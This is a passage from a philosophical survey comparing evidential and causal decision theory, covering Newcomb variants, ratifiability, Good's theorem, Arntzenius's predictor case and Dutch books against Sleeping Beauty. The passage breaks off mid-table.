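Jeffrey's results fit utilities of 100 for smoking without cancer, 95 for quitting without cancer, 1 for smoking with cancer and 0 for quitting with cancer. Smoking then has a news value of about 90.8 and quitting about 92.6, so the EDT agent quits. But if it became certain whether it had the gene, it would prefer to smoke either way, by 4.2 if it had the gene and by 4.96 if it did not.

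According to the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells developed in 1981 and 1982, a reflective agent never gets into this position, because it has already learned from its craving whatever smoking could reveal about the gene. The argument assumes that the gene influences smoking only through beliefs and desires. If the gene made people reason badly, or weakened their resolve just as they reached for the packet, an agent could know its craving exactly and still learn something from what it did. This possibility seems rather contrived for smoking, and the defence is convincing in that case. It is much less convincing in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor might foresee the outcome of the agent's whole deliberation, including any reasoning about tickles. Isaacs and Levinstein think it unclear whether the defence works there.

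Jeffrey himself came to doubt that these cases are decisions. He suggested that a smoker who accepts Fisher's hypothesis is not so much making up his mind as "trying to discover how it is already made up". He complained that Newcomb problems specify both how probable each state is given each act and how probable each act is given each state. Together, these figures determine the probability of each act before the agent starts to deliberate. If all the correlations are 99 per cent, for example, the agent must be 50 per cent confident that it will take one box. However, the usual statement of the problem gives the predictor's accuracy only for people who take one box and for people who take two, which leaves open how confident the agent is that it will take one box.

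Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* describes less accommodating responses from other defenders, including stonewalling ("Just one box for me, thank you"), calling the cases incoherent, and arguing that an ideal evidential agent would take both boxes.

### Ratifiability

Jeffrey published his own repair in 1983, in the second edition of his book. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, his maxim was to choose for the person you expect to be once you have chosen. The agent supposes that it has settled on an act and asks whether, on that supposition, some other act would be better. If so, the agent discards the first act as unratifiable. From the acts that remain, it picks the one with the highest expected utility.

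Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, made this precise. Write U(B | A) for the expected utility that B would have by the CDT formula if the agent had already updated on doing A:

U(B | A) = Σ Pr(K | A) × u(K, B)

An act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every alternative B. In Newcomb's problem with the 99 per cent predictor, an agent that supposes it will take one box is 99 per cent sure that the million is there. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If the agent supposes it will take both boxes, it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the million is there. Taking one box is then worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable, and a ratificationist takes both boxes.

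Jeffrey had hoped to get this answer without causal concepts. His informal version compares performing A with performing B, given that the agent has chosen A. It assumes that the choice already provides all the relevant evidence, so that performing the act adds none. That assumption fails if a predictor can also foresee when the agent will choose one act but perform another. Skyrms's definition doesn't depend on separating choice from performance, but it requires a list of states K that the agent's acts cannot influence, and drawing up that list takes causal judgement.

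Ratifiability does not make the two theories agree everywhere. Skyrms imagines a nice demon who never errs and rewards people for doing what he predicted, with 1 unit for act 1 and 2 units for act 2. An agent starts out 90 per cent confident that the demon predicted act 1. Under CDT, act 1 is worth 0.9 and act 2 is worth 0.2, while under EDT they are worth 1 and 2. Both acts are ratifiable, so requiring ratifiability does not settle the disagreement. With a mean demon, who punishes people for doing what he predicted, neither act is ratifiable, so the requirement rules out both.

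### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information never lowers expected utility. Savage had already proved a version of the result. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms found that Frank Ramsey had sketched another on two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

For example, the bettor at the races backs Red Cadeaux if he has no further information, for an expected utility of 6. Suppose he can wait to hear whether the groom reports a limp. If the groom reports one, which has probability 0.3, he will back Dunaden for an expected utility of 7.5. If the groom doesn't, which has probability 0.7, he will be about 96 per cent confident in Red Cadeaux, and backing it will have an expected utility of about 7.71. Waiting therefore has an expected utility of 0.3 × 7.5 + 0.7 × 7.71 ≈ 7.65, which is 1.65 more than betting immediately.

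For the general proof, let E stand for each thing the agent might learn, and let EU(A | E) be the expected utility of A after learning it:

Choosing now = max over A of [ Σ Pr(E) × EU(A | E) ]

Choosing after learning = Σ Pr(E) × [ max over A of EU(A | E) ]

Call the best act without information A\*. If an agent learned E and then did A\* regardless, its expected value would be the same as if it chose now, because its present credences are the average of the credences it might come to have. But after learning E, the agent can choose whichever act is then best, and that act is never worse than A\*. The expected value of learning first is therefore at least as large as that of choosing now. It is larger if some possible finding would make A\* no longer one of the best acts.

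Skyrms points out that the proof assumes that looking changes neither the thing observed nor the options. He illustrates this with a film scene in which Costello lights his and Abbott's only match to check that it is dry, which uses it up. The proof also assumes that the agent is certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best act.

A further assumption, implicit in the notation, matters most for EDT. The same Pr(E) appears in both lines, so each finding must be equally probable whether or not the agent looks. This requires that neither the choice to look nor the act the agent would choose without looking be evidence about the states. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the condition that an EDT agent needs: for every act A and every finding E, Pr(E | decline to look, and do A) must equal Pr(E | look).

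### A dollar for a closed box

EDT agents can violate this condition. Skyrms credits this observation to a 1980 article by Adams and Rosenkrantz and to his own work of 1982. As an example, he offers the agent in Newcomb's problem a free peek into the opaque box. The predictor is just as accurate for people who get this offer. The EDT agent knows that if it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, and that people who do this usually see that the opaque box is empty. It therefore turns down the peek, because the opaque box is very probably empty if it looks and very probably full if it declines and takes only that box.

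In the version that Isaacs and Levinstein call Optional Newcomb, the experimenters will show the agent what is in the opaque box unless it first pays them $1. The agent then takes one box or both. The predictor has foreseen both decisions, and put the million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to take one box.

The agent works backwards. If it sees the contents, it will take both boxes. If it pays, it will still be ignorant when it chooses, and will take one. With a 99 per cent predictor, the news values are:

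V(look) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

V(pay) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 − 1 = 989,999

With a predictor who practically never errs, an EDT agent expects about $1,000 if it looks and about $999,999 if it pays a dollar not to look. It therefore pays, and with the 99 per cent predictor it would pay up to $979,000. A CDT agent does not pay, because it will take both boxes whether it looks or not, so the information cannot change its choice.

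Is this a money pump? The possible plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Million in the box | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $1, take one box | $999,999 | −$1 |
| Look, take one box regardless | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Look, take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Looking and then taking one box regardless is $1 better than what the EDT agent does in both states, so the dollar is a certain loss. The agent also regrets the loss by its own standards. Before looking, it values that plan at $990,000, a dollar more than the plan it follows, and it pays only because it foresees that it would not stick to the better plan. In ordinary Newcomb, by contrast, the EDT agent gives up $1,000 without regret. The seller has no unfair advantage, because he can name his price without knowing what is in the box.

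Yet Isaacs and Levinstein do not find the case very damaging. The dollar buys protection against a later choice that the agent now considers a mistake. If the agent could bind itself to take one box, it would do so and keep the dollar. People often have good reason to guard against their future choices. Skyrms mentions Ulysses, who expected the sirens' song to make him stop believing that the rocks were dangerous. But Ulysses was protecting himself against a false belief, whereas the EDT agent expects to learn only the truth and to reason from it correctly.

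Much depends on whether the middle plan was available. Gustafsson defended money pumps by arguing that the job candidate's later self abandons the better plan only because of the cyclic preferences under criticism. A critic of EDT can't use this reply unchanged, because the later choice here is to take an extra $1,000 in plain sight, which followers of EDT and CDT would both do. So the critic has to find fault with the agent's earlier preference for one box, or with the later switch to preferring both. The two sides were already disputing the earlier preference in Newcomb's problem. The switch is a new problem for EDT, because the agent can predict it whatever the box contains, and a CDT agent prefers both boxes throughout. A defender can answer that what an act is evidence for ought to depend on what one already knows. That explains the switch, but the agent still pays for it. I would count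 Optional Newcomb as a money pump in form, though an odd one, since the agent it supposedly exploits usually leaves with $999,999.

An agent that insisted on ratifiability would not pay to avoid looking, because it would take both boxes whether or not it looked. But Skyrms points out that an EDT agent has no reason to adopt this requirement. Testing an act for ratifiability means updating on one's own decision and then choosing again, which is another way of acquiring free information. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that runs the test takes both boxes, with a news value of $11,000, while an agent that skips it takes one box, with a news value of $990,000. By its own standards, the EDT agent should pay as much to avoid reconsidering as to avoid looking.

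### Causal decision theory and free evidence

Skyrms concluded that Good's theorem holds for CDT. It does hold when observing is not evidence about the states. But Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic acts and the value of evidence in causal decision theory*, found that a CDT agent may also reject a free observation when observing is evidence of something it does not cause.

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a simple case. An agent will take either a black box or a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to look, and $2 in the white box if she expected the agent not to look. The other box is empty. The agent is 50 per cent confident that she expected it to look.

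If the agent does not look, it will take the white box, which is worth 0.5 × $2 = $1 by its present credences. If it looks, it will become confident that she predicted it would look, and will take the black box, which is worth only 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 by those same present credences. So a CDT agent would pay up to 50 cents not to look out of the window. If it pays 20 cents, it ends up 20 cents worse off in every state than if it had looked and still taken the white box. The agent prefers that plan in advance but knows it would not follow it. Critics make the same complaint about EDT in Optional Newcomb.

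Maher showed that a CDT agent never rejects free evidence if it can control its future choices. With such control, the agent at the window could look, take the white box and lose nothing. But an EDT agent with the same control would still refuse to look, and would pay up to about $1 to avoid looking, because looking is itself a sign that the $2 is not there.

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, asks whether adding ratifiability to CDT would help. He considers a minimal version, principled ratificationism, which only forbids unratifiable acts. Under his assumptions, looking at free evidence is always ratifiable. The agent supposes that it has decided to look and updates on that decision. Its credences then already include the evidence its decision provides, so it evaluates looking and not looking with the same probabilities, and Good's argument applies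 again. He assumes, among other things, that the agent updates rationally, foresees its later choice, and does not treat that later choice as further evidence about the states. The last assumption excludes Newcomb's problem.

The result means only that the agent is always permitted to look, but not required to. At the window, an agent that has decided not to look expects $2 in the white box, so paying 20 cents not to look is also ratifiable.

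Dziurosz-Serafinowicz also gives an example meant to show that declining to look can be unratifiable, so that the agent must look, but the example contains an error. Looking raises the agent's credence that a coin lies heads up from 0.5 to 0.6, and he assumes that declining leaves it at 0.5. Since the agent is equally likely to look or decline and has no other option, declining must lower the credence to 0.4. With that correction, declining is ratifiable. Looking could still be compulsory if the evidence were more informative about the coin, or if the coin and the decision to look were more weakly linked.

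## 2007 to 2014: the predictor who says whether a bet will win

In Optional Newcomb, an EDT agent pays to avoid information. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, instead described a bettor who loses money because she receives true, free information. His motto, taken from Edith Piaf's "Non, je ne regrette rien", was that nobody rational should make a decision she can already tell she will regret. *Erkenntnis* published the paper in 2008 under a longer title that credits Piaf.

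### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Mary is going to bet on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She is convinced that the Yankees will win 90 per cent of them. Before each game she must choose one of two bets:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

With no further information, the Yankees bet is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 and the Red Sox bet is worth 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.7. Mary's bet doesn't influence the game or provide evidence about it, so she should back the Yankees according to both EDT and CDT.

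Now suppose that a perfect predictor, who foresees both the games and Mary's bets, tells her before each bet whether she will win it. He doesn't tell her which team will win. If he says she will win, she expects to gain $1 given that she backs the Yankees and $2 given that she backs the Red Sox. If he says she will lose, she expects to lose $2 given that she backs the Yankees and $1 given that she backs the Red Sox. An EDT agent therefore backs the Red Sox after either announcement.

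Since the Yankees still win nine games in ten, Mary loses an average of 70 cents a game. She would have gained an average of 70 cents a game if she had ignored the announcements and always bet on the Yankees. According to Arntzenius, a CDT agent would do this. Its bet cannot influence who wins, so it evaluates both bets using its credence of 0.9 in a Yankees win, whatever the predictor has said.

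### Desire Reflection

Arntzenius had already argued, earlier in the paper, that EDT violates a principle he calls Desire Reflection. He modelled it on Bas van Fraassen's principle that an agent's credence in a proposition should equal the credence it expects to have later. Write D₁(X) for how desirable X is to the agent now, D₂(X) for how desirable it will be at a later time, and E₁ for the agent's present expectation. Then the principle is:

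D₁(X) = E₁[D₂(X)]

The principle allows for changes of taste. Someone may like bananas better today and know that she will like oranges better tomorrow. But she should not want a banana for tomorrow's lunch if she knows that tomorrow morning she will want an orange instead.

Arntzenius gives two reasons to accept this. The first is a money pump. A customer pays a juice stand 10 cents today to change her order for the day after tomorrow from orange juice to coffee, although she knows that tomorrow she will pay 10 cents to change it back. He concedes that a customer with foresight might not pay the first 10 cents, but still finds such a predictable switch worrying. His second reason supports only a weaker principle, that updating on evidence should not by itself produce a violation, but this is all he needs against EDT. He argues that if a friend who started with your credences and utilities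 has learned something more, and can advise you but not tell you what he learned, you should take his advice. Your future self, if she has merely learned more, is in the same position as the friend.

His example of a violation is a small Newcomb problem. The opaque box holds $10 or nothing, the other box holds $1, and the predictor is 90 per cent accurate. Taking only the opaque box has a news value of $9, and taking both has a news value of $2. Mary types her choice into a computer, and before anyone acts on it she sees what the boxes contain. By then she is no longer sure what she typed. Whether she sees $10 or nothing, she will hope that she chose both boxes, and she can foresee this when she chooses one box.

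The violation comes from the weights. If M stands for each message the agent might receive, then:

Present news value of A = Σ Pr(M | A) × V(A and M)

Expected future news value of A = Σ Pr(M) × V(A and M)

An act's expected future value can differ from its present value if the act is evidence about which message will arrive. In the baseball case, the Red Sox bet will be worth exactly $1 more than the Yankees bet after either announcement, so its expected future value is also $1 higher, but before the announcement the Yankees bet is worth $1.40 more. CDT weights each K by Pr(K) in both calculations, and an agent's present credences are the average of those it expects to have. CDT therefore satisfies the principle, as long as nothing the agent learns before acting changes what the act would achieve in each K.

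In *Desire Reflection*, Schwarz rejects Arntzenius's equation. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $1 and gives its buyer a 50 per cent chance of winning $1,000. Because of an administrative error, someone who doesn't buy a ticket still has a 0.01 per cent chance of the prize. Mary buys a ticket. Later she forgets whether she bought one, and learns only whether she won. Whether she won or lost, she will hope that she saved the dollar. She could foresee this preference, yet buying the ticket was plainly right.

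Arntzenius could reply that the ticket helped to cause the result, and restrict his principle to information about things the agent cannot affect. It's not obvious that the restricted principle would cover the baseball case. The announcement comes before the bet, but it is about whether the bet will win, which depends on what Mary chooses.

Schwarz prefers a principle closer to van Fraassen's original: on the supposition that an act will later have desirability x for the agent, it should have desirability x now. EDT satisfies this principle. For example, on the supposition that she will hear "you will win", Mary already values the Red Sox bet at $2 and the Yankees bet at $1. But she can still foresee that she will abandon her present preference whatever she hears, which is what a money pump requires.

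### Turning "Why ain'cha rich?" around

Defenders of EDT treat the wealth of one-boxers in Newcomb's problem as an argument against CDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a version by Ahmed and the philosopher Huw Price, which goes roughly as follows:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing brings a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
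3. Therefore one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. Therefore CDT commits anyone facing the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that one-boxing is rational. Arntzenius uses the baseball case to turn the same argument against EDT. Backing the Yankees foreseeably brings a higher average return than backing the Red Sox, yet EDT recommends the Red Sox. If a foreseeably lower return discredits CDT in Newcomb's problem, it should discredit EDT here. He concludes that the argument gives no reason to reject CDT. He adds that if both boxes were transparent, people who still took only one would end up richer than followers of either theory.

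### Whether the example is coherent

Ahmed and Price (2011) made two objections to the baseball case in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*. They first argued that the case is "subtly incoherent", drawing on Michael Dummett's discussion of backward causation. In *Bringing About the Past* (1964), Dummett argued, roughly, that someone cannot reasonably believe both that her present act brings about an earlier event and that she can find out, independently of what she intends to do, whether that event happened. If she could find out, she could learn that it had not happened and then perform the act anyway.

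Mary's beliefs have a similar tension. Once she hears that she will win, she believes that whichever team she bets on will win the game. But she also believes that the Yankees will win 90 per cent of the games, however she bets.

The conflict can be shown exactly if Mary tosses a fair coin to choose her bet after each announcement. If the announcements are all true, the Yankees win when the predictor says she will win and the coin selects the Yankees, or when he says she will lose and it selects the Red Sox. After either announcement, the coin selects the required team half the time, so the Yankees win half of all games. For them to win 90 per cent, the coin would have to select the Yankees more often after "you will win" and the Red Sox more often after "you will lose". So the announcements can't all be true if the Yankees keep their record and Mary's bets are independent of what she hears.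 Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty because nothing fixes in advance how often the opaque box is full.

If Mary's bet determined who won, CDT would also recommend betting on the Red Sox. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, make a version of this point about Newcomb's problem, arguing that if declining the $1,000 causes the predictor to have put the million in the box, CDT recommends one-boxing. But Arntzenius needs the games to be independent of the bets, since otherwise we could not use the Yankees' record to work out how much an EDT agent loses.

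Suppose the bettor in his example is committed to backing the Yankees and hears that she will lose. She should infer that the Red Sox will win. If she keeps to her commitment, she loses $2 and the announcement is true. If she acts on her inference by switching to the Red Sox, and it is correct, she wins and the announcement is false. A perfect predictor would have foreseen the switch and said something else, or nothing.

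Leong, in *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds*, makes the general point that a prediction has to be true only of the bet that the agent actually makes. He also notes that, for some ways of responding to the predictor, no true announcement exists. There are four ways to respond if Mary has to bet:

| How Mary responds | True announcement if the Yankees will win | True announcement if the Red Sox will win |
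|---|---|---|
| Always backs the Yankees | "You will win" | "You will lose" |
| Always backs the Red Sox | "You will lose" | "You will win" |
| Yankees after "win", Red Sox after "lose" | Either | None |
| Red Sox after "win", Yankees after "lose" | None | Either |

Arntzenius's comparison involves only the first two rows. The predictor can always make true announcements to someone who always backs the same team, so one such bettor can average +$0.70 and the other −$0.70 without contradiction. The charge of incoherence does succeed against the idea that Mary faces a long run of free choices, each of which she could make either way without changing the announcements or the Yankees' record. That is awkward for Arntzenius, but it is a weak defence of EDT, which still recommends the row that averages −$0.70.

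The committed Yankees bettor is also a problem for Arntzenius's claim about CDT. Suppose a CDT agent is 90 per cent confident, before the announcement, that it will back the Yankees, and treats its bet as independent of the game. It assigns probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to backing the Yankees and losing, and the same probability, 0.1 × 0.9, to backing the Red Sox and losing. So when it hears that it will lose, its credence in a Yankees win falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The Yankees bet is now worth −$0.50 and the Red Sox bet +$0.50, so the agent leans towards the Red Sox. But as it becomes confident that it will back the Red Sox, the same announcement becomes evidence that the Yankees will win, and it leans back towards the Yankees.

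Arntzenius avoids this by assuming, in a footnote, that his CDT agent has no credences about which bet it will make. It is odd that he needs this assumption, because later in the paper he criticizes CDT for the same kind of instability. His example there is a man deciding whether to press a button that will kill all psychopaths. The man would take pressing it as a sign that he is a psychopath himself.

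A causal decision theorist might try to remove the instability by changing how the agent uses the announcement. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow (2021) argues that agents should not always take foreknowledge for granted when deliberating. Mary could accept that she will lose the bet she is going to make without assuming that she would also have lost the other one. This stops her from reasoning as if both bets would lose, but a confident Yankees bettor who hears that she will lose still has evidence that the Red Sox will win. The average of +$0.70 is for someone who always bets on the Yankees, and a CDT agent that knows its own habits may not always do so.

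### Which bets belong in the average

Ahmed and Price's second objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of bets. When Mary chooses, she has already heard an announcement, so they think she should compare her bet only with others that follow the same announcement. Over 100 games in which the Yankees win 90, the two constant bettors do as follows:

| | After "you will win" | After "you will lose" | Total |
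|---|---|---|---|
| Always backs the Yankees | 90 × $1 = $90 | 10 × −$2 = −$20 | $70 |
| Always backs the Red Sox | 10 × $2 = $20 | 90 × −$1 = −$90 | −$70 |

Each Red Sox bet brings $1 more than a Yankees bet made after the same announcement. The Yankees bettor still finishes $140 ahead of the Red Sox bettor, because she hears good news 90 times and the Red Sox bettor hears it 10 times. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

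Ahmed defends the narrower comparison in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), with an example about a medical check-up. Every Monday, people can pay a dollar to see a doctor, who prescribes something if they need it. The outcomes, including the fee, are:

| | If you are ill | If you are well |
|---|---|---|
| See the doctor | 0 | 1 |
| Stay at home | −1 | 2 |

People mostly go for a check-up when they already feel unwell. Of the Mondays on which someone has a check-up, 90 per cent fall in weeks when that person is ill, compared with 10 per cent of the Mondays on which someone stays away. The average outcome is therefore 0.1 for those who go and 1.7 for those who don't. Suppose you have been dizzy and fainting all weekend. You are almost certainly ill, so you should go, and the higher average among people who stay at home is irrelevant. Ahmed thinks the announcement, like the dizzy spells,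 provides more specific information, so the Yankees' record is still true but no longer settles what Mary should do.

This comparison is flawed because your symptoms do not depend on whether you will see the doctor. Someone who never had check-ups would faint just as often. But someone who always backed the Yankees would be told nine times out of ten that she was going to win, and someone who always backed the Red Sox would be told so once in ten. The predictor bases the announcement partly on how Mary will bet. Her bet does not cause what he said, but a policy she adopted before he spoke would affect it. Ahmed is right that people should use their most specific evidence about an illness, but it doesn't follow that an agent should judge a way of betting only within groups whose sizes depend on it.

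In a 2021 commentary on Ahmed's book, Schwarz attacks the argument from wealth more generally. Ahmed defends it by saying that "foreseeable" means foreseeable on the evidence the agent has when choosing. If Mary knows that she will win, the Red Sox bet foreseeably brings more, so EDT has not recommended a foreseeably worse option. Schwarz grants this, but asks why anyone should evaluate decision rules that way. EDT already recommends comparing expected payoffs conditional on the act and the agent's present evidence, so an argument for EDT that relies on this standard has EDT as a premise.

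Schwarz would compare agents for whom everything outside their control is the same. People who fly first class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying a first-class ticket doesn't make them richer, because the two groups did not start with the same money. In Newcomb's problem, he would compare people whose opaque boxes have the same contents, and among those the two-boxers always get $1,000 more than the one-boxers. Schwarz and Ahmed each choose the population in which their own theory does better. Ahmed complains that nobody can justify Schwarz's choice without begging the question. Schwarz agrees, but replies that the same is true of Ahmed's.

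Weatherson also doubts that defenders of EDT can use the argument, and he gives a case in which nothing is announced about the agent's own bet. A fair coin lands, and only the chooser sees it. The chooser then says "Up" or "Down", and a demon who has accurately predicted the chooser's strategy tries to guess how the coin landed. After heads, every theory recommends Up. After tails, an EDT agent says Down, because it expects 44 units of utility from Down and 34 from Up. Since the agent says Up after heads and Down after tails, the demon can always work out how the coin landed, and the agent averages 42 units. An agent that follows Gallow's version of CDT says Up in both cases, so the demon has to guess at random, and the agent averages 127.

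Most of that advantage comes from a payoff of 400, which the chooser gets if the coin lands heads, the chooser says Up and the demon guesses wrong. If this payoff were below 60, EDT would have the higher average, even though the payoff doesn't affect the choice after tails, the only one on which the two theories differ. Weatherson concludes that such averages measure which theory it would have been best to adopt at the outset, and neither theory tells an agent to choose on that basis. He does not present the case as an argument against EDT. The case also doesn't favour every form of CDT, since Arntzenius's own version agrees with EDT about what to do after tails.

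### How bad Mary's loss is

The dispute over comparison classes matters less because Mary herself would object to her losses in advance. Before the predictor speaks, she values a policy of always backing the Yankees at +$0.70 a game and the policy she will actually follow at −$0.70. She calculates these figures from her own credences and news values, so a critic does not need to assume CDT.

Ahmed sees nothing wrong with one act being rational before some information arrives and another being rational afterwards. He is certainly right about the bettor at the races, who changes horses only if he hears about the limp. But Mary will switch to the Red Sox whatever she hears, even though she would prefer beforehand not to switch.

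By the earlier tests for exploitation, the agent in the original case loses an expected $1.40 a game compared with always backing the Yankees. The loss is not certain, and her plan is not dominated, because whenever the Red Sox win she ends up $4 better off than if she had backed the Yankees. She knows the whole arrangement beforehand, but the predictor knows more than she does, so the case fails the strict standard, under which losing to a better-informed opponent proves nothing. It passes the looser standard Briggs suggested, because the predictor behaves exactly as she expects.

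A seller can turn the expected loss into a certain one by offering Mary earplugs for $1. If she buys them, she will not hear the announcement and will bet on the Yankees.

| Plan | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Buy earplugs, back the Yankees | $0 | −$3 |
| Listen, back the Yankees regardless | +$1 | −$2 |
| Listen, back the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Buying the earplugs has a news value of −$0.30 and listening has a news value of −$0.70, so Mary buys them, and she would pay up to $1.40. Whichever team wins, she then does $1 worse than if she had listened and backed the Yankees regardless of what she heard. As in Optional Newcomb, she prefers that plan beforehand but foresees that she would not carry it out. The seller needs no information about the game. Unlike the agent in Optional Newcomb, Mary gets no good news from declining to listen, because whether she wears earplugs is no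 evidence about who will win. Also unlike that agent, she expects to lose money overall after paying for the earplugs.

If Mary could sit out a game after hearing the announcement, she would do so whenever the predictor said she would lose, because $0 is better than −$1. To make money from her, the exploiter has to get her to commit, before the predictor speaks, to betting on every game.

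## 2010 to 2015: Dutch books against agents who forget

Mary loses money because she hears from a predictor who can foresee every game. An EDT agent who forgets some of her own choices can lose money to a bookie even without a predictor. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) describes a set of bets that guarantees such an agent a loss, although the bookie knows no more than she does. The example is a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about credence that philosophers had already tried to settle with bets.

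### Halfers and thirders

On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that makes her forget the first awakening. Beauty knows all this, but when she wakes up she can't tell what day it is. How confident should she then be that the coin landed heads?

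Halfers answer 1/2. Beauty was 50 per cent confident of heads on Sunday, and she already knew that she would wake at least once, so she seems to learn nothing about the coin by waking. Thirders answer 1/3. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only about a third of the awakenings would follow heads. Adam Elga, who presented the problem in 2000, gave a different argument for this answer. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, since the researchers could just as well wait until Monday night to toss the coin. And if she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think it was Monday rather than Tuesday. The three possible awakenings are therefore equally probable, and only one follows heads. The dispute continues, and Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, offers a new argument that everyone should be a thirder.

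The two sides disagree about self-locating credence, which is confidence about where or when one is rather than what the world is like. Conditionalization doesn't settle the disagreement, because it is a rule for adding information, and Beauty has also lost track of the date. For the same reason, she can't rely on Skyrms's proof that nobody can make a Dutch book over time against an agent who conditionalizes.

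Forgetting also makes Beauty's choice today excellent evidence of what she chose yesterday or will choose tomorrow. Unlike someone with an intact memory, she doesn't know what she did yesterday, but if she was awake, she had the same information, preferences and decision rule as today. EDT takes this evidence into account, but CDT ignores it because her present choice has no effect on the other awakening.

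### Four kinds of bettor

In 2004 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock published a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday, a bookie sells Beauty a ticket for $15 that pays $30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her a ticket for $10 that pays $20 if it landed heads.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday ticket | −$15 | +$15 |
| Monday ticket | +$10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday ticket | no bet | −$10 |
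| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

A halfer who follows CDT considers every ticket fair and would want to buy if the bookie cut his prices slightly. A thirder who follows CDT refuses the tickets on waking, because each is worth 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 10 ≈ −3.33 to her.

A halfer who follows EDT also refuses them, as Arntzenius had explained in 2002. She reasons that if the coin landed tails and she buys now, she buys on both days and loses $20. Buying therefore has a news value of 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, raised this as a difficulty for Hitchcock and proposed another Dutch book, in which Beauty learns that it is Monday before she bets. Lewis thought that a halfer should then become 2/3 confident of heads. Such a halfer would pay $20 for a ticket that pays $30 on heads. If she had also bought Hitchcock's Sunday ticket, she would lose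 $5 however the coin landed. EDT doesn't help her, because there is only one Monday and her choice is not evidence about any other bet. A "double halfer", who stays at 1/2 after learning the day, would avoid this loss.

In 2010, Briggs examined all four ways of combining an answer to the puzzle with a decision theory. A thirder who follows EDT is also vulnerable to a Dutch book. The Sunday bet gains her $15 on heads and loses her $15 on tails. The bet on waking loses her $20 on heads and gains her $5 at each of the two wakings on tails, so she loses $5 overall either way. On waking, she values the second bet at 2/3 × (5 + 5) − 1/3 × 20 = 0, so any discount makes her accept it. Briggs also proved that the other two combinations are safe, at least when Beauty always wakes with the same information.

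| | Follows CDT | Follows EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | Loses to Hitchcock's bets | Safe |
| Thirder | Safe | Loses to Briggs's bets |

The pattern comes from how often each bettor counts the extra awakening. Let W be a possible outcome of the coin toss, Pr(W) its probability on Sunday, N(W) the number of times Beauty wakes if W occurs, and X(W) what she gains from one bet in that case. The safe bettors accept a bet on waking exactly when

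Σ Pr(W) × N(W) × X(W) > 0

The factor N(W) belongs there because Beauty makes the bet N(W) times. A thirder who follows CDT includes it in her credences, since she gives more weight to outcomes in which she wakes more often. A halfer who follows EDT includes it in the payoffs, since she assumes she bets the same way every time. A halfer who follows CDT leaves it out, and a thirder who follows EDT includes it twice.

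An example in another paper from the same year, Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, isolates the double counting. Each time Beauty wakes, she chooses Left or Right. Left pays $5 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays $2 if it landed tails. On Sunday, she values always choosing Left at 1/2 × 5 = 2.5 and always choosing Right at 1/2 × (2 + 2) = 2. But when she wakes, a thirder who follows EDT calculates:

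V(Left) = 1/3 × 5 = 5/3

V(Right) = 2/3 × (2 + 2) = 8/3

She chooses Right because the second awakening after tails raises her credence in tails from 1/2 to 2/3 and also doubles what she expects to win if the coin landed tails. She loses 50 cents in expectation, but the loss isn't certain, since she comes out ahead whenever the coin lands tails. An anonymous reviewer supplied the example.

After Briggs's result, a defender of EDT could treat such losses as an argument against thirding and become a halfer. Conitzer's Dutch book is designed to rule out that response.

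### White, black and grey rooms

In Conitzer's variant, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she has forgotten Monday. She can see only the colour of her room, which two fair coins determine. The first lands white or black and sets the colour of Monday's room. The second lands on "grey" or "opposite". If it lands on "grey", Tuesday's room is grey. If it lands on "opposite", Tuesday's room is white if Monday's was black, and black if Monday's was white.

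The bookie offers two kinds of bet, with Conitzer's units read here as dollars:

- Bet 1, on Sunday, costs $20 and pays $42 if the second coin lands grey.
- Bet 2, each time Beauty wakes in a white or black room, costs $24 and pays $33 if the second coin landed opposite.

| | White, grey | White, opposite | Black, opposite | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
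| Monday's room | white | white | black | black |
| Tuesday's room | grey | black | white | grey |
| Bet 1 | +$22 | −$20 | −$20 | +$22 |
| Bet 2 on Monday | −$24 | +$9 | +$9 | −$24 |
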